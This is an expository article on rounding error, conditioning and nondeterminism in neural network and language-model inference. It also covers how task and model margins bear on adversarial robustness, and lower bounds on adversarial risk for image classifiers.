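In a sum of n products, each weight collects at most n factors of the form 1 + δ. Their product differs from 1 by at most nu / (1 − nu), provided that nu is less than 1. The activation function φ adds a relative error of at most ℓu, where ℓ is a small constant that depends on the software; for the S-shaped function tanh, Beuzeville and colleagues found ℓ = 2. To express this error as a change to the layer's weights, they divide it by the condition number of φ. To first order, the backward error of one layer is then at most

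(n + ℓ/κ_φ) · u.

The computed output of the whole network is provably the exact output of a network in which each layer's weights have changed by no more than that layer's bound. These bounds do not multiply from layer to layer. Depth matters when we use them to bound the forward error, because the condition number of a deep network can be very large. According to *LAMP* (2026), a paper on low-precision language models, worst-case bounds on a network's final rounding error grow exponentially with depth, but the error of each step is much easier to control.

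Dividing by κ_φ is a problem where the activation function is flat. GELU, which many language models use, has a minimum of about −0.170 at an input of −0.752. Its condition number there is zero, so the bound becomes infinite, as Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro (2026) point out in *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference*. Beuzeville and colleagues had excluded this case, reasoning that a function with condition number zero is constant and has no rounding errors, but GELU is flat only at a single point. If rounding pushes the result slightly below the minimum, no input to GELU could have produced it exactly, though the result is still accurate. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* that the rounded evaluation of layers with GELU is forward stable. In every layer but the last, one can also avoid the division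 by assigning the activation error to the next layer's weights, which multiply GELU's output.

The worst case assumes that the rounding errors all push in the same direction. If they have mean zero and earlier errors do not predict later ones, they partly cancel, and the term n shrinks to λ√n. The constant λ sets the level of confidence, because the bound for each weight fails with probability at most 2·exp(−λ²/2). These probabilities add up over the weights. The table gives both terms for n = 1,000, ignoring the activation function.

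| Format | Unit roundoff u | Worst case, n·u | Probabilistic, √n·u (times λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double precision (64 bits) | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Single precision (32 bits) | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Half precision (16 bits) | 0.00049 | 0.49 | 0.015 |
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 0.0039 | 3.9 | 0.12 |

For 1,000 operations in bfloat16, nu is 3.9, so the worst-case theorem does not apply. The probabilistic estimate is about 0.12λ, or a 12 percent change in the weights if λ is 1. But at λ = 1 the formula for the failure probability gives 1.2, which is more than 1, so 0.12 is an estimate of typical size and not a guarantee. One of Beuzeville and colleagues' test networks has 897,000 weights. To be 99 percent sure that the bound holds for all of them, λ must be about 6.2, which raises the estimate to about 0.76.

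Real systems usually do better than the last row of the table. Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro note that hardware often multiplies bfloat16 numbers but adds the products in 32 bits. The weights in large trained networks are also often spread evenly around zero. Beuzeville and colleagues show that a constant, typically about 2.5, then replaces √n in the bound, however long the sum is. For bfloat16, this gives a backward error of about one percent.

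Ordinary rounding to the nearest number is deterministic, so its errors may not cancel as the probabilistic theorem assumes. Stochastic rounding satisfies the assumption because it rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro compared the two on DistilGPT-2, a small language model, keeping only six significant bits in layers with sums of up to 3,072 terms. Ordinary rounding raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to 2.21 times its normal value, while stochastic rounding raised it to 1.15 times. Ordinary rounding did better at the last layer, which scores the possible next tokens, because the random errors there disturb the scores unevenly.

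### Measuring the backward error

To test their bounds, Beuzeville and colleagues ran networks in single precision and treated double-precision results as exact. In single layers of random weights, the √n estimate matched the measured errors almost exactly when all the weights were positive. When the weights were centred on zero, the estimate was too pessimistic and the constant bound fitted better. They then trained two networks to classify small images of clothing, both with about 90 percent accuracy, and measured the errors on ten test images throughout training. The constant bound was again much closer to the measured errors than the √n estimate.

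The second network was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small filters across the whole image. Its backward error was about ten times smaller than the first network's, but its forward error was about the same, so its condition number must have been about ten times larger. Beuzeville and colleagues suggest that convolutional layers typically make networks more sensitive, but the evidence is weak because the two networks also differed in depth and activation functions.

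The backward errors in these experiments are approximations. Beuzeville and colleagues replaced the network with a linear function that approximates it near the given weights and input, and for which a standard solver can find the smallest change that explains the output. The exact backward error is much harder to compute. Suppose a trained classifier would label a picture "cat" in exact arithmetic, but rounding changes the computed label to "dog". The backward error is the size of the smallest change that would make the exact model output "dog". If only the picture may change, this is the smallest adversarial perturbation towards "dog"; if the weights may change as well, it is the smallest combined attack on both. Computing the exact backward error therefore means finding the smallest successful attack, and *Adversarial attacks via backward error analysis*, a 2021 paper by largely the same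 team, uses this connection to construct attacks.

Both test networks were tiny by current standards. Budzinskiy and colleagues analysed transformers, the networks behind most language models, in which each layer adds its result to a running vector called the residual stream. Their worst-case bound depends on the size of the weights and on how fast this vector grows. Experiments with the language model GPT-2 confirmed one consequence of the bound, that scaling the weights that write into the stream leaves the relative rounding error about the same, as long as the stream grows in proportion. Part of the sensitivity to rounding therefore depends on how people design and train the network, even though it counts as conditioning once the weights are fixed.

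### Very small steps in language models

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, report much more dramatic numbers for two language models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. A language model first converts its input into lists of numbers, called embeddings. Islam and colleagues moved the embedding x by a distance ε in a chosen direction v and recorded the vector that the network computes just before it scores the possible next tokens. They then divided the change in this vector by the size of the step:

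D = ‖m̂(x + εv) − m̂(x)‖ / ε.

They found three regimes, depending on the size of the step:

- With large steps, such as 0.1, the response depends on the direction, broadly as the model's derivatives predict. For the prompt "The capital of France is", Llama stretches a small change by a factor of 615 in the most sensitive direction and by almost nothing in the least sensitive one.
- With steps near 10⁻¹⁰, the direction hardly matters and D becomes enormous. Islam and colleagues call this regime chaotic.
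- With still smaller steps, not a single bit of the output changes.

They also moved the embedding in tiny steps and computed the same ratio for each pair of neighbouring outputs. They used 200 prompts for Llama and 20 for GPT-OSS, with each set split evenly between general-knowledge questions and harmful requests. The median ratio was zero in all four groups, but the means ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million.

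Islam and colleagues describe such values in their introduction as condition numbers above a million, and they say in their discussion that the results contradict classical conditioning theory. But a condition number describes the exact function as the step goes to zero, and they state in their results that they make no claim about that limit. If the computed output jumps by 0.0001 over a step of 10⁻¹¹, the ratio is ten million. With a stretch of at most 615, the exact model would move by at most about 6 × 10⁻⁹, so almost the entire jump comes from rounding. By the triangle inequality, the rounding error must be at least about 0.00005 at one of the two points. If the same jump occurred over a step half as long, the ratio would double, although the rounding error would be no larger.

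The measured changes were small. The largest distance between the first output of a series and any later one was between 0.0001 and 0.0003 in three of the groups and about 0.015 in the fourth. Most steps didn't change the output at all, which is why the median was zero. A few steps made the output jump, and dividing that jump by the tiny step size gave a huge number. Islam and colleagues give the same explanation.

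Two more of their experiments support this. In the first, the chaotic regime moved to much smaller steps when they switched to double precision and to larger steps with bfloat16, whereas the slope of the exact function cannot depend on the number format. In the second, a single measurement gave a sensitivity above 900, which is more than the exact derivative allows in any direction. Averaging ten measurements, each with a small random shift of the input, gave about 600, close to the true value of 615.

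The rounded program behaves erratically at these scales. Once a step is large enough to change a bit in an early layer, the later layers round different numbers and make different errors, which is probably why the step's direction matters so little. Islam and colleagues suspect that this erratic behavior causes a significant share of failures in multi-agent AI systems, but their experiments did not involve any such system.

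### When rounding changes a word

A jump of 0.0001 matters only if it changes the model's choice of token. Under greedy decoding, which picks the token with the highest score, rounding can change the choice only if it shifts the gap between the two best scores by more than the size of that gap. In Islam and colleagues' series of steps, the gap averaged between 0.5 and 1.0 and hardly changed. To see frequent changes in the chosen token, they searched for an embedding at which two tokens were almost tied. They then evaluated a fine grid of points within 10⁻⁸ of it, and about 16 percent of neighbouring points had different top-scoring tokens.

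Ordinary text contains near ties as well. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the same model answered the same question on two hardware set-ups. At one position, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, while the second gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. The two runs produced different text from that token on. Neither the task nor the trained model can account for the difference in probabilities, because both were the same in each run.

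Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how often the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, using three models and 2.6 million token positions. They express the gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, in units called nats. The median gap was between 4 and 19 nats, depending on the model. A gap of 4 nats means the most likely token is about 55 times as likely as the next. But about one percent of positions had a gap below 0.1 nats, and roughly one in 10,000 had a gap below 0.001. Moving a bfloat16 calculation from one type of graphics processor to another shifted the gap by a median of 0.063 nats.

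The share of positions with a gap below a given small size is proportional to that size, at roughly 0.1 per nat. A shift of 0.063 nats therefore exceeds the gap at about 0.6 percent of positions, and in half of these cases it has the sign that reverses the order. This gives a chance of change of about 0.3 percent per token, or 61 percent for at least one change in an answer of 300 tokens. Cooper and colleagues made similar predictions from the full distributions, and the median ratio of predicted to measured rates was 1.5. Ten times less rounding error therefore gives ten times fewer changed tokens, but changes remain possible at any finite precision.

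Yuan and colleagues measured the consequences on twelve set-ups, combining two types of graphics processor, two processor counts and three batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), all with greedy decoding. When a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before answering, attempted 30 competition problems in bfloat16, its accuracy varied across the set-ups with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. In 32-bit arithmetic it did not vary. On a set of 500 problems, more than 90 percent of the answers differed in wording in bfloat16, compared with 2.2 percent in 32 bits, but the bfloat16 accuracy varied by only about one point. Most of the changed tokens evidently led to an equally good answer.

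### Making the output repeatable

The same computer can return different answers to the same prompt because the order in which it adds numbers depends on the batch size, which changes with the number of other people using the server. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives this explanation, as does *LLM-42* (2026). The post also shows that an earlier common explanation, that a graphics processor adds numbers in whatever order its parallel parts finish, is mostly wrong, since repeating the same matrix multiplication gives the same bits every time.

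Thinking Machines asked a model with 235 billion parameters to write about Richard Feynman 1,000 times with greedy decoding, and got 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were always the same. At token 103, the texts began to differ: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are correct. With programs that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, these programs took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* keeps the faster programs but regularly checks their tokens against a replay with a fixed order of addition, and goes back if the two disagree.

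Neither method makes different types of processor agree. LayerCast, which Yuan and colleagues introduced, comes close by storing the weights in 16 bits and doing all the arithmetic in 32. Cooper and colleagues also fixed the order of every addition in the matrix multiplications, which then gave exactly the same bits on three generations of Nvidia processors. Across twelve combinations of model and test, the text differed between processors for 31 to 100 percent of the problems with ordinary bfloat16, and for at most 0.5 percent with LayerCast. With the fixed order, one problem in one combination still differed, by a single token. The difference came from the attention step, which combines information from different positions in the text, because Cooper and colleagues had not fixed the order of additions there. Their method was also 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

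During this work, Cooper and colleagues found that differences that looked like rounding errors came from the prompt. One model's standard prompt contained the current date, so tests that ran past midnight gave the processors different inputs. Until they held the date constant, this alone made the results appear to depend on the hardware for up to 37.6 percent of the problems.

A repeatable output is not necessarily more accurate. Fixing the order of addition in a bfloat16 program makes the same rounding errors occur every time, but it does not make them smaller. *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* presents images constructed so that the same classifier gives each one three different labels, depending on which software library does the arithmetic. Using the same library everywhere would make each image's label consistent, but that label could still be wrong, since at most one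 of the three is correct.

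## How sensitive a classification task is

If a classifier gives an image different labels when run with different software libraries, the image must lie very close to a boundary between two of the classifier's labels. People may still all agree on what the image shows, because the boundary between the correct labels can lie elsewhere. Judging the classifier therefore requires measuring how sensitive the correct label is to small changes in the image, which the ordinary condition number does not do.

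The equation x² − 2x + c = 0 has two real roots if c is less than 1, one if c equals 1, and none if c is greater than 1. If the task is to count these roots given c, the condition number is zero at c = 0.5, because no small change in c affects the answer. It is also zero at c = 0.999999, although a change of one millionth would alter the answer there. At c = 1 it is infinite. Cucker (2014), in *A Theory of Complexity, Condition and Roundoff*, points out that every task with a finite list of answers has this problem, and describes the condition number as "of little use" for such tasks. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) proves that a classifier is continuous only if it gives every input the same label, so any classifier that gives more than one label must have boundaries.

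A network's scores change gradually, so their slope can be measured, but it can't show how sensitive the task is because the task has no scores. The slope can mislead even about the model. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) notes that rescaling the scores does not change any label. Multiplying them all by 100 makes them 100 times as steep and leaves every decision the same.

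### Distance to the nearest ill-posed problem

Numerical analysts call an input ill-posed if its condition number is infinite. For matrix inversion, the ill-posed inputs are the singular matrices, which have no inverse. The smallest relative change that makes a matrix A singular is exactly 1/κ(A), so a matrix is badly conditioned when it is nearly singular, and only then. *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (2026) credits this result to Schmidt, Eckart, Young and Mirsky for Euclidean lengths, and to Gastinel and Kahan for every matrix norm that comes from a vector norm.

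Half of the proof takes a few lines. If A + Δ is singular, then some nonzero vector v satisfies (A + Δ)v = 0, which means v = −A⁻¹Δv. Taking norms gives

‖v‖ ≤ ‖A⁻¹‖ · ‖Δ‖ · ‖v‖,

so ‖Δ‖ is at least 1/‖A⁻¹‖. Dividing by ‖A‖ shows that the relative change is at least 1/κ(A). The other half consists of finding a Δ that attains this value. For the two nearly parallel lines, whose matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.0001), κ was about 40,004. Setting both coefficients of y to 1.00005 makes the rows identical. This changes each row by 0.00005, and 0.00005 divided by ‖A‖ = 2.0001 is about one part in 40,000.

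Demmel's *On condition numbers and the distance to the nearest ill-posed problem* (1987) found a simple relationship of this sort for many problems of numerical analysis besides matrix inversion. Higham's *What Is a Condition Number?* lists matrix eigenvalues and polynomial roots as further examples. For roots, the ill-posed inputs are polynomials with a multiple root, such as the double root at 1 where a standard program lost half its digits of accuracy.

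For tasks with finitely many answers, Jim Renegar proposed turning the theorem into a definition. According to Cucker, the condition number is then the size of the input divided by its distance to the nearest boundary between answers. For the root-counting task this is c / |1 − c|, which equals 1 at c = 0.5 and about a million at c = 0.999999. Unlike the old definition, the new one can be used to work out how precisely a machine must compute. The machine needs about six correct digits to determine that 0.999999 is less than 1, and one or two for 0.5.

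### Task margin and model margin

The task margin at an input x is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different right label:

M_f(x) = the smallest ‖z − x‖ over all inputs z with f(z) ≠ f(x).

A small margin means that the right label is sensitive. Replacing f with m gives the model margin, the distance to the nearest input that the model labels differently. Papers on adversarial perturbations mostly report the model margin, which is also called "robust radius" or "minimum distortion", as *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) notes. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) and von Berg and colleagues both average it over the data to describe a classifier with a single number.

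Suppose the model labels x correctly. If its margin is smaller than the task's, its label changes at some point where the right label is still the same, so the model is too sensitive and makes an error there. If its margin is larger than the task's, the right label changes at some point where the model's label does not, which is also an error. The distance from x to the nearest error is at least the smaller of the two margins, because if m(x′) and f(x′) differ, at least one of them must differ from the label they shared at x.

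Equal margins do not guarantee that the model is right. Suppose the input is a single number, the right label changes only at 3, and the model's label changes only at −3. At x = 0 the model is right and both margins are 3, but the model is wrong about every number above 3 or below −3.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* reports real cases in which the model margin was too large. Some classifiers of handwritten digits came with a proof that no change up to a certain size would alter their label. A panel of people then labeled digits that had been altered by less than that, and gave them different labels from the classifiers. The proofs were correct, but the guaranteed margin exceeded the task margin.

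Requiring the same margin at every input cannot work if the task margin varies. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate this with the points (−1, 0.9), (−1, 1.1), (1, 0.9) and (1, 2) in the plane. The correct label depends on whether the second coordinate is at least 1. The two points on the left are 0.2 apart, so no classifier can give both a margin above 0.1. The two on the right are 1.1 apart and could each have a margin of 0.55. If the required margin is 0.1 everywhere, a horizontal boundary at height 1 satisfies it but passes closer than necessary to (1, 0.9). If the required margin is 0.2, every classifier makes an error on at least one of the left points.

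Chowdhury and Urner construct a task with cleanly separated categories in which requiring a margin even slightly above the suitable value makes the best robust classifier disagree with the most accurate one on half of all inputs. They propose instead that the model should keep its label constant around each input as far as a Bayes-optimal classifier does. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) also compares the model with a reference classifier, and counts a perturbation as adversarial only if the reference classifier's label does not change.

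### The backward error of a label

The backward error of a label ℓ at an input x′ is the distance from x′ to the nearest input for which ℓ is correct. It is zero if ℓ is correct for x′, and otherwise it is at least the task margin at x′.

Let x be an input with task margin M. Someone changes it into x′ by a perturbation of size d, smaller than M, and the model gives x′ a label ℓ different from f(x). Let z be any input for which ℓ is right. Then f(z) differs from f(x), so z lies at least M away from x. By the triangle inequality,

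M ≤ ‖z − x‖ ≤ ‖z − x′‖ + ‖x′ − x‖ = ‖z − x′‖ + d.

Therefore ‖z − x′‖ is at least M − d for every z that would justify the label, so the backward error of ℓ at x′ is also at least M − d.

With a task margin of 3.0 and a perturbation of 0.2, the backward error is at least 2.8. The nearest input for which the model's answer would be correct is therefore at least fourteen times as far away as the perturbation moved the image. Since the perturbation also left the correct label unchanged, the error comes from the model rather than the task. A lower bound on the task margin is enough to reach this conclusion. Researchers have estimated task margins for several image datasets, and for some artificial data they can calculate the margins of both the optimal and the trained classifier.

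The analysis of rounding used the exact network as the reference, so the backward error of a changed label was the size of the smallest successful adversarial perturbation. If the reference is instead the task's correct labeling, the same label can have a far larger backward error. A label changed by rounding or a tiny perturbation may therefore be nearly right as an evaluation of the model but far from right as an answer to the task.

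The product of condition number and backward error has a counterpart here as well. A label that is wrong at x′ can be right only for inputs whose right label differs from that of x′, and those are at least M_f(x′) away. If we take 1/M_f(x′) as the condition number, then

condition number × backward error ≥ 1

for every wrong label. A label is either right or wrong, so the product cannot bound the size of the error as it does for numbers. But if it is below 1, the label must be right.

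Now suppose that the task margin at x is 0.01 and the perturbation is 0.005. The backward error is then at least 0.005 and may be no larger. If the scanner adds noise of size 0.02, even a perfect reader of the scan could not be sure which label the original deserved. The label is still wrong, but the task's sensitivity accounts for it, just as it accounted for the answer (0, 2) to the two equations when the measurements were uncertain. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proves a related result about classifiers that learn from samples. In the worst case, some of the error caused by adversarial perturbations is unavoidable even for someone who knows the data distribution exactly.

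A wrong label can have a large backward error even when the task margin is tiny. A scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9 lies close to the boundary between the two digits. If the right label is 4, the answer 9 has a small backward error, but the answer 0 has a large one, because someone would have to redraw much of the figure to make 0 right. The task margin depends only on the nearest different label, whereas the backward error depends on the label the model gave.

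### How the measure of change affects the verdict

These distances depend on the norm, so the margin and the perturbation must be measured in the same one. For example, each small colour image in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, consists of 3,072 numbers. If every number changes by 0.06, the largest single difference is 0.06, but the Euclidean norm of the change is 0.06 × √3,072, or about 3.3. The bound would not cover an image with a Euclidean task margin of 3.0.

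Some measures of change also rule out certain changes. For example, a picture might have two pixels, a stroke of brightness 1 and a background of brightness 0. The correct label is "barred" if the background has a brightness of at least 0.05, and "plain" otherwise. Someone dims the stroke to 0.98, and the model answers "barred". In the Euclidean norm, this answer has a backward error of 0.05, about five percent of the picture's norm. That may be excusable if the camera adds a grey haze of similar strength. But if each pixel can change only in proportion to its own brightness, a pixel at zero must stay at zero. No permitted change then makes "barred" correct, so the backward error is infinite and the mistake comes from the model.

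Lucas Beerens and Desmond Higham compared these two kinds of change in *Adversarial Ink*, using a small network that read handwritten digits with 97 percent accuracy. For 1,000 digits, they searched for the smallest change that altered the network's label. The normwise search could change any pixel and measured the total change by its Euclidean norm. The componentwise search could change each pixel only in proportion to its own value, so the ink could fade but the background stayed clean. The table lists the two wrong labels that most often required the smallest change.

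| Original digit | Changes anywhere (normwise) | Changes to the ink only (componentwise) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (42%), 7 (28%) | 2 (19%), 8 (19%) |
| 4 | 9 (64%), 7 (15%) | 9 (36%), 8 (25%) |
| 6 | 5 (52%), 2 (22%) | 5 (39%), 4 (29%) |
| 9 | 7 (42%), 4 (23%) | 4 (63%), 7 (24%) |

The 9 shows the clearest reversal. Beerens and Higham believe this is because one of the two common ways of writing a 4 looks like a 9 without the top of its loop, so removing ink brings a 9 closer to a 4. Turning a 1 into a 3 or a 7 requires extra ink, and when the search could not add any, no single wrong label stood out.

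The choice of measure also affected which network appeared more robust. A convolutional network with 99 percent accuracy resisted normwise changes better than the simpler network did, but most images remained just as vulnerable to changes in the ink. Comparing the networks only by Euclidean distance would therefore overstate how much the convolutional network would help a machine read cheques written with a blotchy pen.

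Both columns of the table describe the network. The task margin would shift too, because a person who can only remove ink can turn some digits into others but not back. A sensible measure reflects the changes images will undergo in use, such as uneven ink on paper or noise across a whole photograph. Cucker similarly concludes that, for condition numbers in general, no single choice suits every purpose.

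A more realistic measure of change can make the margin much harder to calculate, as it does for matrix inversion. Under a componentwise measure, each entry may change only in proportion to its own size, and the distance to the nearest singular matrix no longer equals the reciprocal of the corresponding condition number. *Plank theorems, Gaussian probabilistic estimates and Rump's 100 Euro conjecture* (Zhang, 2026) proves that for a matrix with n rows, the distance is between 1 and n times that reciprocal, and that no factor smaller than n works for all matrices. Computing the distance exactly is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

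### Condition numbers as predictors of vulnerability

Beerens and Higham also tested whether a condition number can predict which images are vulnerable. For 1,000 digits that the network had labelled correctly, they compared the normwise condition number of the network's scores with the size of the smallest label-changing perturbation they had found. The correlation was −0.52, so a larger condition number tended to go with a smaller perturbation, but this relationship accounts for only about 27 percent of the variation. The correlation was weaker for componentwise changes.

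One reason for the looseness is that a condition number doesn't measure how far the highest score is above the others. Let g be the highest score's lead over the second highest at x, and suppose that moving the input by one unit changes its lead over any other score by at most L. An input change smaller than g/L then cannot eliminate the lead, so the label stays the same. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) proves a bound of this form. If two images both have L = 10 but leads of 1 and 5, their labels cannot change for input changes smaller than 0.1 and 0.5, respectively.

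The relative condition number can also change when the labels and slopes don't. Adding 1,000 to every score, for example, makes the scores much larger, so the relative change in them becomes very small. A network could appear well-conditioned for this reason alone. The lead is sometimes a better guide. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* uses it as an easily computed substitute for the model margin in networks trained for robustness, which works as long as inputs with larger leads are farther from the boundary.

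This experiment tests whether one measure of the model's sensitivity predicts another. The condition number comes from the network's slopes, and the smallest perturbation is an estimate of the network's margin. Neither depends on the correct label of the altered digit, so even a perfect correlation between them would not show whether the sensitivity comes from the task or from the model.

Comparing several models on the same task, as with AlexNet and VGG-19, is more informative. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared networks trained with different seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in training. It measured certified robustness, meaning a proof that no input change up to a given size alters the label. It found extreme differences between the networks, which the task cannot have caused because it was the same for all of them.

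### Worst-case and random changes

A margin is the distance to the boundary in the most damaging direction. Random noise rarely points that way, and almost never in high dimensions. Suppose a random change consists of n numbers, has Euclidean norm R and is equally likely to point in any direction. The squares of its components along n perpendicular directions add up to R², so by symmetry each averages R²/n. The typical movement in any one direction, including straight towards a boundary, is therefore R/√n.

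Suppose a CIFAR-10 image, which consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, lies at a distance of 0.5 from a flat decision boundary. A change of norm 0.5 straight towards the boundary reaches it. Random noise needs a norm of about 0.5 × √3,072, or 28, to typically move the image that far in the same direction, and it then crosses the boundary only about 16 percent of the time. Noise of that size also changes each number by about 0.5, which would ruin the picture.

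Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, give a bound on how often random noise succeeds. If the boundary is flat and lies at a distance a, and one picks a random point within a distance R of the image, the chance of landing on the other side is at most

½ · (1 − a²/R²)^(n/2).

For n = 3,072 and noise up to ten times the distance to the boundary, this is about one in ten million. Sutton and colleagues call such a classifier probabilistically stable but deterministically unstable.

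They then tested trained networks by searching for a small adversarial perturbation of each image. If they found one, they tried 2,000 random changes of up to five or ten times its size. The first three rows of the table give medians over two-category tasks. The last row is for ResNet50, a widely used network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories.

| Images | Numbers per image | Images with an adversarial perturbation | Of these, fooled by random changes up to 5 times as large | Up to 10 times as large |
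|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53% | 13% | 57% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77% | 5% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90% | 3% | 41% |
| ImageNet (ResNet50) | 150,528 | 94% | not measured | 2.5% |

An image counts as fooled if any of the 2,000 random changes altered its label, so a single change was much less likely to do so. Random changes are still less effective than adversarial perturbations, but the flat-boundary formula does not fit the last column. Under that formula, 2,000 random changes should fool at most about one CIFAR-10 image in 5,000, but they fooled two in five. Either the boundaries of these networks curve or lie close to the image in many directions, or the search missed adversarial perturbations smaller than the ones it found. Sutton and colleagues extend their theory to curved boundaries, where the chance of crossing also depends on how steeply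 the boundary bends towards the image.

Random testing works if the margin is small enough. Sutton and colleagues describe a case in which the typical distance to the boundary shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, so random noise of a fixed size keeps a constant chance of crossing it. A noise test can detect a margin of about R/√n, but it misses margins that are several times larger and still tiny compared with the noise. On CIFAR-10, adding even large random noise during training left the networks about as susceptible to adversarial perturbations as before, while their accuracy fell considerably.

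The task also responds differently to random and worst-case changes, so a fair comparison applies the same kind of change to the task and the model. A model that keeps its label under random noise may still have a margin far below the task margin. Whether this matters depends on who or what changes the input. Partial pivoting is acceptable despite its failures because they are rare. The same argument can justify a classifier whose only disturbance is sensor noise, but not one that faces people who search for the worst-case change.

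## Limits on robustness that hold for every classifier

To find the task margin of one picture, someone has to judge altered versions of it. It is easier to ask how often even the best possible classifier must fail on a whole collection of inputs if an attacker may change each one by up to a distance ε. A classifier's adversarial risk is the share of inputs at which such a change can produce a wrong answer, and its robust accuracy is the remaining share. Training cannot push the risk below the lowest value that any function achieves, so that minimum comes from the task and any risk above it comes from the model.

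### Eight points and two classes

Suppose eight points are equally likely, four of them cats and four dogs, and an attacker may move each point by up to 1. One cat lies 1.6 from one dog, and every other cat-dog pair is more than 2 apart. The attacker can move the close cat and the close dog to the spot halfway between them. A classifier that gives a fixed answer there is wrong about one of the two. Each has a probability of 1/8, so its adversarial risk is at least 1/8. Answering at random does not lower this bound, because a classifier that answers "cat" at that spot with probability p has a risk from the two points of (1 − p)/8 + p/8, which is also 1/8.

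A simple classifier reaches this limit. It labels every point within distance 1 of a cat as "cat" and every other point as "dog", so it always classifies the cats correctly. It also classifies three of the dogs correctly, because the attacker cannot move them within distance 1 of any cat.

This calculation compares the classifier's answer with the label of the original point. A classifier could be correct at the halfway point if its answer were compared with the right label there instead. The risk of 1/8 is therefore the share of points misclassified because an attacker can move them to where the right label has changed or the original label can't be determined. This sensitivity comes from the task, but most robustness tests would count it as a failure of the classifier.

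When there are many close pairs, only pairs that do not share a point add to the limit. If one cat is close to three dogs, a classifier can give up the cat and stay right about all three dogs. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turned this kind of counting into a general bound. Optimal transport is the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Here one pairs each cat with a dog, at no cost if the two are at most 2ε apart and at a cost of 1 otherwise. If C is the lowest possible average cost and both classes are equally common, then

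lowest possible adversarial risk = ½ · (1 − C).

In the example, one of the four pairs is free, so C is 3/4 and the risk is 1/8. The same calculation works for continuous distributions, and *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derived further explicit bounds for them.

### More than two classes

With three or more classes, an attacker may be able to move several points to the same place. In *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) list every group of differently labelled points that lie within ε of some common location, counting each single point as a group too. They give each group a weight, and the weights of all the groups containing a given point must add up to that point's probability. Linear programming finds the weights with the smallest total, W, and the lowest possible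 adversarial risk is 1 − W. In the example with eight points, the close pair and the six other points each get a weight of 1/8, so W is 7/8 and the risk is again 1/8.

Suppose three equally likely points come from three different classes. If an adversary can move all three to the same input, the lowest possible risk is 2/3. If it can move any two to the same input but not all three, each pair gets a weight of 1/6 and the lowest possible risk is 1/2. Only a classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels wherever two points can meet achieves this. A deterministic classifier can guarantee the correct label for at most one of the three points, so its risk is at least 2/3.

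Ten classes of 100 points could form 100¹⁰ groups of ten points, so García Trillos and colleagues consider only groups of up to two or three points. This limits the attacker's options, so the result can be too low, but it is still a valid lower bound. For the three points that can all meet, using only pairs gives 1/2 instead of 2/3. In tests with 100 images per class from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and from CIFAR-10, the results for groups of two and of three were nearly identical as long as the risk stayed below 30 percent.

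These bounds count a wrong label as 1 and a right one as 0. Networks are usually trained with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the right label. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, García Trillos and García Trillos (2025) extended the method to this loss and others, and tried it on 200 images of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. For the close cat and dog, the best prediction gives each label a probability of 50 percent, so each of the two points has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Averaged over all eight points, the lowest possible loss is about 0.17, compared with 0.125 when counting only wrong labels.

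### Distances between classes in real data

Applying these bounds to a real dataset requires knowing how close its classes come to each other. Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this for four image datasets, defining the distance between two images as their largest difference in any single pixel. In MNIST, where black is 0 and white is 1, the closest two training images with different labels were 0.737 apart. The usual attack changes each pixel by at most 0.1. Across the four datasets, the separation was three to seven times the usual attack size, except for a handful of very noisy images.

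Changing two images by at most ε each can make them identical only if they start at most 2ε apart, so the transport bound for these collections is zero once the noisy images are excluded. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest example attains this bound on the examples themselves, because after a change of at most ε, each example is still closer to its original than to any example of another class. The classifier may still be inaccurate on new images, which may have no close example of their own class.

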